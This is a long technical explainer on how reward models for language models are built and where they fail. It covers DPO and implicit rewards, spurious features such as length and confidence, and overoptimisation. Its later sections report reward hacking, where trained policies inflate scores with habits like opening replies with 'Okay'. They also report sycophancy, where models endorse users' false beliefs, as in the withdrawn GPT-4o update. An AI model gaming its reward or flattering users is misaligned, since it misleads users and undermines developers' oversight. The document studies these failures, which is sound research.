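On the three models where Jiang and colleagues compared all the rewards, RLVRR scored 2.0 to 2.5 points above the reward model and 6.9 to 8.2 above BLEU. The style checks contributed part of the gain, since the smaller Qwen model scored 28.3 without them, about the same as with the reward model. Choosing the keywords well also helped, since replacing them with random words from the reference lowered the score to 27.0, still above BLEU's 23.8. Using one reference instead of three made little difference.

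RLVRR may also avoid some of BLEU's trouble with mathematics. After training on mathematics problems with RLVRR, the smaller Qwen model averaged 51.1 on six mathematics tests, up from 46.1. Training with a program that checked the final answer gave 51.9. Preparing RLVRR's references and checks for 10,000 prompts cost about $21. Computing its reward lengthened each training step by less than 1%, compared with about 8% for the reward model.

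No people rated the responses in this study, so RLVRR's advantage over supervised fine-tuning has not been tested against human judgement, a test that ROUGE failed. AI judges graded most of the open-ended benchmarks. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was made by OpenAI, as was GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the references and checks. Similarities in style between the two models' outputs could have raised RLVRR's scores. When Llama 3 70B wrote the references and checks instead, the smaller Qwen model's score fell from 31.1 to 28.9, but this was still slightly better than supervised fine-tuning on ten times as many of Llama's responses. The advantage over fine-tuning therefore does not depend on OpenAI's references.

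## Whether likelihood can itself serve as a reward model

OpenAI's comparison with human raters, in which likelihood did poorly, used the likelihood under a single model trained to imitate example summaries. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) that a comparison of two models' likelihoods can express anything an ordinary reward model can. The two models are a policy trained on preference pairs and the reference policy from which its training started. A response scores well if training made it more probable. DPO fits this score to the preference pairs, so developers need neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

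### A reward written as a ratio of likelihoods

The ideal policy under a KL penalty is the one in Tan and colleagues' formula, which can also be written as:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Putting this into the penalised reward, r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], and averaging over the responses of any policy π gives:

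β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second part is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are the same, so π* is the best policy.

The formula for r(x, y) also works in reverse, because any trained policy is the best policy for some reward. Computing that reward exactly would require Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both because they answer the same prompt. It cancels, which leaves the DPO loss:

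L = −log σ(β log [π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])

This is the usual reward model loss with β times a log-likelihood ratio in place of the score. Researchers call such a score an implicit reward model, and a network with a scalar head an explicit one. Like the KL penalty, the implicit score is a sum over tokens:

r(x, y) = β Σₜ log [π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)/π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

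Each training step makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, giving the most weight to pairs that the current score ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

In its first tests, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. When GPT-4 compared summaries of Reddit posts with human-written references, it chose DPO's summaries about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. When people compared the two methods' summaries, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. These tests measured the quality of the policies' own responses, not how well the implicit score ranks responses from other sources.

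### What the ratio can express

Rafailov and colleagues proved that, if the reference policy gives every response some probability, any reward function can be converted in exactly one way into β times a log-likelihood ratio by adding an amount that depends only on the prompt. Adding this amount does not affect preferences between responses to the same prompt, so in principle an implicit reward model can represent any preferences that an explicit one can under the Bradley–Terry model.

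Likelihood can therefore express quality, but likelihood under a model of typical text still does not measure it. The ratio gets its information about quality from the preference labels, and dividing by the reference policy's likelihood removes the effect of how common a response was to begin with. The argument about distance from a reference answer does not apply to the ratio, because a reference policy is a model, not an answer to copy.

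Suppose the question is again how much of their brain people use. These could be the probabilities before and after training, with β = 1:

| Response | Reference policy | Trained policy | Implicit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ten percent" | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.41 |
| "Virtually all of it" | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.10 |

The true answer's implicit score is 1.5 higher than the false answer's, which predicts that 82% of raters would prefer it. Yet the trained policy gives the false answer more often. Ranking the two by the trained policy's likelihood alone would favor the false answer, so a developer who wants the implicit score has to keep both the trained policy and the reference model.

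Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) objected in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO rewards an improvement over the reference policy, which may still leave the worse response more probable. In such cases, they argued, DPO and reinforcement learning optimise for different goals. But with the same reward, β and reference policy, the formula for π* gives the same probabilities in the example, and they accept that the ideal policy from reinforcement learning can also favour the worse response. The example therefore shows a drawback of staying close to a poor reference policy, whichever method developers use. Yang and colleagues' more specific worry is that DPO's updates weaken as the gap over the reference policy grows, so training may stall before the better response becomes more probable.

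### What each token's ratio means

The sum over tokens might seem to require that each token has some quality of its own. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that the ratios have a different meaning. If V is the best total reward the policy can expect from an unfinished response, allowing for the KL penalty, then for an ideal policy:

β log [π*(yₜ | …)/π_ref(yₜ | …)] = reward for token t + V after token t − V before token t

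Usually only the last token receives a reward, so the ratio for each earlier token measures how much that token changed the reward the whole response is likely to get. In "About eight minutes", the first word might have a ratio near 1 while "minutes" has a much higher one. A sum over tokens can therefore score the whole response, provided each ratio reflects the likely continuations.

Training does not guarantee that the individual token scores have this meaning. The preference label constrains only the difference between two answers' total scores, and many sets of token scores give the same totals. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes a related problem in models that learn from labels on complete answers to predict the outcome from the full sum. Developers then use partial sums to score individual reasoning steps, which the models were not trained to do.

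### The same preferences by a longer route

If the ratio can represent any reward, training a separate reward model and then running reinforcement learning seems unnecessary. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under three assumptions, this two-stage route ends at the same policy as maximizing likelihood directly. The assumptions are that the set of possible reward models is the same as the set of rewards that policies can define, that training finds the best solution at each stage, and that the network can represent the resulting policies.

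This is because both routes fit the same preference pairs. A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it learned from. New responses from the policy add no human judgements, since the reward model scores them.

In practice, training results did not match the theorem. Swamy and colleagues tested two routes on OpenAI's Reddit summary task with the Pythia family of open models. They used DPO for both so that they would not be comparing two different algorithms. The direct route trained the policy on the human preference pairs. The longer route first trained an explicit reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same supervised model. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO used the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries as a new preference pair.

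GPT-4o consistently preferred the policies from the longer route, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate. This advantage stayed roughly the same when Swamy and colleagues reduced the preference data. The longer route also improved a policy that had already been through DPO, without any new human labels. It improved that policy more than a second pass through the original pairs did with the same number of training steps.

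Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved the results, which counts against the idea that the new pairs made optimisation easier simply by being more numerous. Another possibility is that an explicit reward model is better at using varied data. To test this, they used training summaries that all came from the supervised model, with GPT-4o choosing between them. The longer route only roughly matched direct DPO when it started from that same model, but it still improved a policy already trained with DPO, which would not be expected under this explanation. Both routes also used the same kind of penalty for leaving the reference policy. These tests make each explanation less likely to account for the whole gap, though several could still contribute.

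On held-out pairs, explicit reward models predicted preferences best, implicit models without a reference policy came second, and ordinary DPO models came last. The order was the same when each model's score was used to pick the best of many summaries. So even when tested on familiar data, the implicit models had learned less from the same labels, although they can in theory represent the same preferences.

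### Judging as an easier task than writing

Swamy and colleagues explain the gap by proposing that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A problem has a generation–verification gap if recognising a good solution is easier than producing one. They give the example of a maze, where a reward model only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right direction from every square.

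On this explanation, the longer route first finds a fairly simple rule for judging responses and then considers only policies that score well under that rule. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the preference pairs but do not correspond to any simple rule, so it needs more data to find a good one. With unlimited data, the longer route's advantage should disappear.

The formula for token ratios helps explain why the two tasks are not equally hard despite the equivalence. Converting a policy into a reward only requires taking logarithms, while converting a reward into a policy requires working out, at every token, how well each possible continuation is likely to turn out. An implicit reward model learns a policy from the start, so training it still involves this work.

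Some evidence suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that training a reward model first, then optimizing the policy against it, would lose its advantage on tasks where judging is no easier than writing, and they tested this on two such tasks.

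In one experiment, the model had to summarise each post in two words, which leaves little to plan, and the longer route raised the win rate by only about one percentage point. In the other, the better summary was the one with the higher ROUGE-L score against the human reference. A program that judges by this rule must have the reference summary for each post, so it could simply copy that summary. Here the longer route gave no improvement, while a second pass of ordinary DPO helped slightly.

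Both results match the prediction, but they come from one dataset and one family of fairly small models. Shorter summaries and ROUGE-L labels also affect things other than how difficult judging is relative to writing.

### Learning through meanings or through tokens

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) give a different reason why implicit reward models rank responses less accurately. They work out how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of some other response y′ to a prompt x′.

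They assumed that the hidden states stay fixed and that training adjusts only the final layer. For an explicit reward model, this layer is the scalar head, and the change in score is:

Δr(x′, y′) = ηg × h(x′, y′) · [h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)]

Here h(x, y) is the hidden state after the whole response, and η is the training step size. The factor g is larger when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. The dot product is positive when the new response's hidden state aligns more closely with that of the preferred response than with that of the rejected one. Hidden states contain a lot of information about meaning, so a response with a similar meaning to the preferred one can gain even if the two share no words.

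For an implicit reward model, the final layer is the one that gives the next token's probabilities. For small steps, the change is:

Δr(x′, y′) ≈ ηgβ² × [S(y_w) − S(y_l)]

S(v) = Σₖ Σₗ ρₖₗ(v) × h(x′, y′ before token k) · h(x, v before token l)

The sum compares every position in the new response with every position in a training response v. The coefficient ρ, which can be negative, depends on the tokens at those positions:

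ρₖₗ(v) = [1 if y′ₖ = vₗ, otherwise 0] − π(y′ₖ | x, v before l) − π(vₗ | x′, y′ before k) + m

The last term, m, is the probability that the model would pick the same token if it sampled once at each position. When the two tokens match, ρ is positive, so if the contexts are similar, the new response's score moves in the same direction as the training response's. When the tokens differ but each would have been likely in the other's place, as with synonyms, ρ is often negative. Training on one wording can therefore lower the score of another with the same meaning.

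Suppose the model answers a question with one word and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "No" 0.3, and "Certainly" and "Never" 0.1 each. A rater prefers "Yes" to "No". For "Certainly", the coefficient is −0.24 when the training word is "Yes" and −0.04 when it is "No". The difference is −0.20, so the score of "Certainly" falls even though it means much the same as "Yes", and the score of "Never" falls by the same amount. Training directly adjusts only the weights for "Yes" and "No", and the other two words lose probability because the probabilities must add up to 1.

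Razin and colleagues formalized this in a theorem. Its main assumptions are that the hidden states are fixed, every training response is a single token, both kinds of model can fit all the training pairs, and the training steps are small. For pairs of single-token responses that never appeared in training, training changes an implicit reward model's scores for both responses equally, so they remain tied and its accuracy stays at 50%, however good its hidden states are. An explicit reward model eventually ranks correctly at least the pairs that the widest-margin rule for the training pairs' hidden states can separate. This could be all of them or very few, depending on how well the hidden states represent the relevant difference.

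Real responses have many tokens, and developers usually train the whole network. The theorem therefore identifies a possible cause, but experiments are needed to measure how large its effect is in practice.

### Paraphrases and new subjects

Razin and colleagues produced an extreme version of the problem in a controlled experiment. They used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, and wrote four preferred responses that agreed and four dispreferred responses that disagreed. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from four small language models, this time adjusting the whole network, and then tested them on paraphrases of the eight responses.

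The explicit and implicit models both scored 1.0 on the original wording, meaning they ordered every pair correctly. On the paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 1.0, while the implicit ones scored 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on new prompts. Guessing would give 0.5, so the implicit models almost always ranked the paraphrases backwards. With only eight responses, the models could easily learn particular words, so ordinary preference data should produce a smaller effect.

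Razin and colleagues next trained both kinds of reward model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used UltraFeedback, a set of general chat responses, or RewardMATH, a set of mathematical solutions. The table gives average ranking accuracy:

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
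| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics test | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The chat results only partly fit the explanation. The explicit models stayed ahead on reworded and translated responses, but they lost 8.7 points, about twice as much as the implicit models, so their lead shrank. Razin and colleagues reply that ordinary held-out responses are already new wordings of familiar kinds of content, which would explain why the implicit models were behind before any rewording. That is plausible, but if it is right, the paraphrased test adds little on its own. The mathematics results are stronger evidence because the implicit models fell almost to chance on another mathematics test, but the two tests may differ in more than wording.

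After training on chat, implicit reward models were about 10 points more accurate than explicit ones on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that other factors affect how the two kinds generalise. A developer who expects the subject to change, rather than the wording, has no clear reason to prefer an explicit reward model.

Two further checks ruled out simpler causes of the gap. An implicit score uses the hidden states at every token, while an explicit one normally uses only the last token's, but training explicit models on every token's hidden state showed that this difference did not explain the gap. The implicit score's reference policy did not explain it either, as a test with the policy removed showed.

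Razin and colleagues also asked a language model whether a response was good and used the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. These models behaved much like explicit reward models when the wording changed. The weakness therefore comes from scoring a response by the likelihood of its own tokens, and scores based on the probability of a verdict need not have it.

Implicit scores from finished models also do worse than explicit reward models. *RMGAP* (2026) tests how reward models handle varied preferences, and includes the implicit score of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained with DPO. This score was higher for the preferred response in 55.4% of pairs, while explicit reward models of similar size were correct in 61.9% to 70.0%. The models were trained on different data, so the gap cannot be attributed to the type of score alone.

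### Judging without being able to write

Researchers disagree about why implicit reward models rank responses less accurately than explicit ones. Swamy and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of learning to generate good responses, since an implicit reward model is also a policy. Razin and colleagues argue that an implicit reward model can learn to rank responses without learning to generate good ones.

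Their proof uses the fact that the score depends on how much a response's probability has changed, not on how high it is. An implicit model can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one without multiplying the probability of correct responses by more than e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy produces a correct response once in 10¹⁵ attempts, the trained policy could rank every correct response above every incorrect one and still produce a correct response only about once in 45 billion attempts.

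Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists know of no fast method for finding one in every network. The researchers trained reward models from Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on pairs of one valid and one invalid route. On new networks, the implicit models had an accuracy of 0.993 and the explicit ones 0.980. Yet the implicit models generated no valid routes, even for the networks in their training data.

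This refutes the general claim that an implicit model must learn to generate good responses before it can recognise them. It also weakens Swamy and colleagues' account of why implicit models did worse on held-out summary pairs. The result comes from only one artificial task, though, and the theorem shows that such a judge can exist, not that training will usually find it. The task also suits implicit models because valid and invalid routes list the same points in different orders, with no synonyms to distort a score that relies on particular tokens.

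The result does not affect the finding that a separate reward model led to better summaries. A policy has to write responses, which can be difficult even if its implicit score is good at distinguishing better responses from worse ones. Razin and colleagues accept that this generation–verification gap may explain differences between the policies the two routes produce, and suggest that reliance on particular tokens could be a second cause.

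Swamy and colleagues' two special tasks do not settle which cause matters more. When ROUGE-L supplies the labels, reliance on particular words should do little harm, because ROUGE-L itself gives credit for particular words. Two-word summaries leave less room for different wordings of the same content. The advantage of a separate reward model could therefore have disappeared on both tasks for either reason. A more decisive experiment would vary the wording while keeping the difficulty of writing the same.

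During ordinary DPO training, a policy can also get better at ranking responses while getting worse at writing them. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports an experiment on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data in which the policy's implicit score kept getting better at predicting held-out preferences as the policy moved further from the reference policy. Its win rate, the share of its responses that beat the reference policy's, rose at first and then fell. In a run that used a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, both the reward and the win rate rose throughout. However, DPO had the higher win rate when both policies were still close to the reference policy.

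One possible reason is that the implicit score counts every token's log ratio equally, whereas an early mistake can spoil everything the policy writes after it. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tried to give early tokens more influence by cutting the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. This raised a DPO-trained Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge, from 12.9% to 24.7%. For a Llama 3 model already trained to follow instructions, the same win rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the score on Arena Hard fell from 36.3% to 29.1%. Cutting the responses also removes length differences from the training pairs, so the greater influence of early tokens may not be the only cause of the gains.

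## What reward models reward by mistake, and what training does with it

A reward model learns whatever helps it predict raters' choices, including features that merely tend to accompany good responses. Researchers call these spurious features. They do limited harm when a reward model scores ordinary responses, because they usually appear alongside quality. During training, however, a policy can learn to produce these features without the quality.

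### How a feature that accompanies quality raises the score

Suppose raters care only about accuracy, and the accurate response is also the longer one in 80% of the training pairs. A reward model that couldn't check any facts would still lower its loss by scoring the longer response higher, whereas length would add no useful information if the model could check every fact. Real reward models detect some errors and miss others, so length still helps them predict which response raters preferred when they can't judge accuracy directly.

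More pairs of the same kind would not solve this. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions fit the same preference data, however large the dataset.

In real data, length and preference are less strongly linked than in this example. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work in which the longer response was preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Reward models trained on those datasets learned from this mild imbalance to give scores that correlated strongly with length.

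Wang and colleagues' own reward model, built from Google's Gemma 2 9B and about 75,000 preference pairs, also favored answers that were longer or had more formatting, such as headings and bullet points. They tested it on RM-Bench, which presents correct and incorrect answers in several styles. When both answers had the same style, the model scored the correct one higher 70.6% of the time. This rose to 87.6% when the correct answer was longer or had more formatting, and fell to 42.4% when the incorrect answer was longer or had more formatting. On general chat prompts, the 42.4% figure dropped to 29.9%.

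Some of the link between reward and length is legitimate. For a harmless request, a full answer is better than a one-line refusal, and it is also much longer. Wang and colleagues found 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred response was an answer at least twice as long. A reward model can learn from such pairs to favour longer responses.

Reward models can also reward confidence instead of accuracy. A writer who knows the answer usually states it confidently, but a language model can state a wrong answer just as confidently. Anthropic's early reward models, for instance, scored a fluent wrong answer about presidential electors much higher than an admission of ignorance.

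Agreeing with the user can raise a response's score because users are often right, which makes agreement often accurate, or because raters may like agreement for its own sake. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites evidence that raters are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. A reward model that rewards agreement for the second reason has predicted the raters' choices correctly, so the error comes from those choices.

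### Scoring every one-word answer

Most studies of spurious features test for one that researchers already suspect, such as length. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, instead had ten openly available reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2, including fragments of words, emoji and computer code.

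The models' scores differed widely, even between models from the same developer. One developer's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own). The same developer's 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma model's lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model's went mostly to fragments of code.

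Both models also gave some of their lowest scores to words for groups of people. The Llama model scored "homosexuals" below almost every other token, including "jihadists". Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear unusually often in the rejected or unsafe responses of preference datasets, so the models learn to treat the words as signs of harm. They did not trace the scores to particular training pairs, but if they are right, the models learn this in the same way that they learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

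The reward models tended to score common words higher than rare ones. For a question about the greatest thing ever, this could be because pleasant words are common in English. But after Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the effect remained statistically significant in five of the ten models for that question, and in eight for a question about the worst thing ever. A reward model starts as a language model trained to predict text, and it may keep some of that model's bias toward probable words. If so, its scores still partly depend on likelihood, which developers adopted reward models partly to replace.

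The wording of the question also mattered. When it asked for the best thing, the models' scores distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones, and when it asked for the worst, the reverse was true on average. Raters are usually asked which response is better. Christian and colleagues suggest that this could make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses, which matters for preventing harm, but they did not test this by changing the question raters were asked.

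The human ranking came from a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The reward models' rankings had an average correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.29 with the human ranking and 0.55 with each other. This means that a model typically put about 65% of pairs in the same order as the visitors and about 78% in the same order as another model. Out of more than 7,000 items, the visitors ranked "Universe" first, whereas its average rank among the models was 320. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, and the models ranked it about 6,600th. The top item was "Unconditional love" for five models, "Sports bra" for another, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for ArmoRM, the model with 19 outputs.

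The visitors were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not. One-word answers are also unlike most of the responses used to train reward models, so some odd scores may never affect a policy. But longer responses offer more room for odd scores. Christian and colleagues used a search program to find high-scoring sequences for the small Gemma model. One of them, "** LIFE.", with the asterisks that mark bold text, scored 9.4, while the best single token, "LOVE", scored 4.6. Many of the longer sequences were ungrammatical.

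### When the score rises and quality falls

Reinforcement learning also searches for high scores. At first, many of the changes that raise the score improve quality too. Later the easy improvements run out, and the policy increasingly raises its score by producing features that the reward model overrates. The score keeps rising while quality levels off and then falls, which is called overoptimisation.

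Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, show this curve in a current model. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on each of two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. A reward model trained on psychologists' preferences scored the replies, and one trained on readers' preferences scored the stories. Both reward scores rose throughout training, but the score on a separate counselling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 by the end, and the score on a creative writing benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8.

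During training, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. An occasional "Okay" is harmless, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot detect that most of the others begin the same way. The habits also appeared in the written reasoning, even though the reward model did not score it. In story-writing runs, the share whose reasoning named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

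Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the shape of the curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for the human raters. It labelled the preference pairs on which they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed these formulas:

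best-of-N: gold score = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

The numbers a and b depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which best-of-N reaches with about 150 samples. Drawing more samples than that raises the proxy score but lowers the gold score. Proxies that were larger or trained on more preference pairs could be optimised further before the gold score declined. The gold model was a neural network with perfectly consistent preferences, so the formulas may describe human raters less well.

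The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves along this curve. When the penalty is weak, training can turn a mild preference among raters into something the policy does almost every time. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal responses 60% of the time, and the policy is equally likely to write either one before training. With a penalty weight of β = 0.05, the optimal policy writes the longer one about 3,300 times as often.

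The penalty on distance from the starting policy discourages good changes as well as bad ones. Gao and colleagues found that it raised the proxy score at a given distance without measurably improving the gold score. In their experiments, it had much the same effect as stopping training earlier, although they warned that this might depend on the training settings.

### How training increases agreement with users

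Sycophancy is a tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false or unwise. Shapira and colleagues worked out when optimisation makes it more common. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting policy's responses that agree with it. Under the ideal policy for a KL penalty of strength β, this share changes by:

p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀)/Z

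Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among responses that agree with the user, m₀ is the same average among those that correct the user, and Z is the average over all responses. Sycophancy increases whenever m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose 30% of the starting policy's responses agree with the false belief and score 0.5, while the rest correct it and score 0. With β = 1, training raises the share that agrees to 41%. With β = 0.25, it raises the share to 76%. If the starting policy never agreed with the false belief, the share would stay at zero.

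When optimisation is weak, comparing the average scores of responses that agree with the user and responses that correct them is enough to predict whether sycophancy will rise or fall. When optimisation is strong, the highest scores in each group matter more. A few excellent corrections could then outweigh many mediocre responses that agree, and sycophancy would fall even though agreement scored higher on average.

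Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions that included a mistaken guess. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, the researchers instructed a language model to write 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. Three reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters then scored the responses. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

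Corrections scored higher than agreement on most prompts. Shapira and colleagues applied best-of-N to responses from a different model that had not been told to agree or disagree. Drawing more samples made the selected response more likely to endorse the mistake on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less likely to on the others. A version of this model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the supervised version.

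Shapira and colleagues did not control for tone or length. The responses that agreed may have been warmer or more assertive, so some of the measured preference for agreement could be a preference for style. The reward models were also small, and companies may use better ones.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become too eager to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Automated tests and trials with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks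 included no specific test for sycophancy, and it went ahead.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worst when the rater is also the person who wrote the prompt, as with a thumbs-up, because a user who holds a false belief will tend to favour the response that agrees with it. Independent raters would not always share the mistake. Nobody has yet tested this by training one model on each kind of rating. The GPT-4o case is consistent with the conjecture but doesn't establish it, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

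### Penalising one feature

The obvious repair is to subtract a penalty from the score when a response has the unwanted feature. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that keeps agreement with a false belief at its original level, which is β log(m₁/m₀) when m₁ is larger than m₀. In the example above, the penalty is 0.5, equal to the advantage that agreement had. Applying it requires a program that reliably recognises when a response endorses a false belief. A policy may learn to exploit that program's errors too, for instance by endorsing the belief indirectly.

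Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty can also shift the problem to another feature. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in the response. The table shows the results without the penalty and with the strongest one, averaged over four runs.

| | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
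| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty shortened responses, but it also made the policy more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty discourages expressions of doubt because they take up tokens, and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher anyway. Shorter responses may also have lowered accuracy by leaving less room to work out the answer. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and response length would have thought the penalty worked.

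Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no test on a fixed set of responses can rule out such failures. Their proof varies only the starting policy and keeps the reward model, the correction and the test the same. The test scores are therefore identical, yet the correction improves one trained policy and harms another. This holds even if the test includes the true quality of every response in the set, because the trained policy may produce responses unlike any of them.

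One published method adjusts reward models' scores to remove their correlation with length. Over all the responses in one benchmark, it lowered the average strength of this correlation from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. But reinforcement learning compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts four of the five models now favoured shorter responses. In three of them, the within-prompt correlation with length was stronger than before the correction.

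Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend optimising against the corrected reward model and measuring other features of the resulting responses, at least length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting bias reported enough to show that a correction had removed one bias without creating another. Twelve did report that quality improved after optimisation, and reported no setting in which it fell, but they did not track the other features.

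### Changing the data or the reward model

Developers can also try to remove the bias from the reward model itself, as Wang and colleagues did by reweighting the training pairs. They used RM-Bench, which has three groups of pairs, including an easy group where style favours the right answer and a hard group where it favours the wrong one. They sampled many slightly altered versions of their trained reward model and recorded how the loss on each training pair varied along with the loss on each RM-Bench group. If a training pair's loss tends to fall when the loss on hard pairs falls, giving that pair more weight should improve accuracy on hard pairs. They calculated weights that should raise the loss on easy pairs and lower it on hard ones, then retrained the model from the start.

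A second version set separate targets for five kinds of prompt. These are the accuracies, averaged over five training runs:

| Test pairs | Original weights | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Same style | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2, a separate test | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

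With three targets, the gap between easy and hard pairs shrank from 45 points to 17, but accuracy did not improve on pairs where both answers had the same style. The model relied less on style without getting better at judging content. The original model could get easy pairs right by favouring the longer answer, so some of the accuracy lost on those pairs had not reflected good judgement.

Another part of the loss was real damage. On harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse, accuracy on easy pairs fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of this to the 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer beat a short refusal. The method had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, because they taught the model to favour length. Resetting those weights to 1 shrank the fall from 44 points to 13 and kept the gain on hard pairs.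 The version with fifteen targets largely avoided the problem but did worse on RewardBench 2.

The same three-target weights also improved other models without being recalculated. They raised accuracy on hard pairs by 16.0 points for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 13.6 points for a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the bias therefore seems to come from the data, although how a model learns from the data also matters. Both the targets and the main test came from RM-Bench, so gains on other tests may be smaller.

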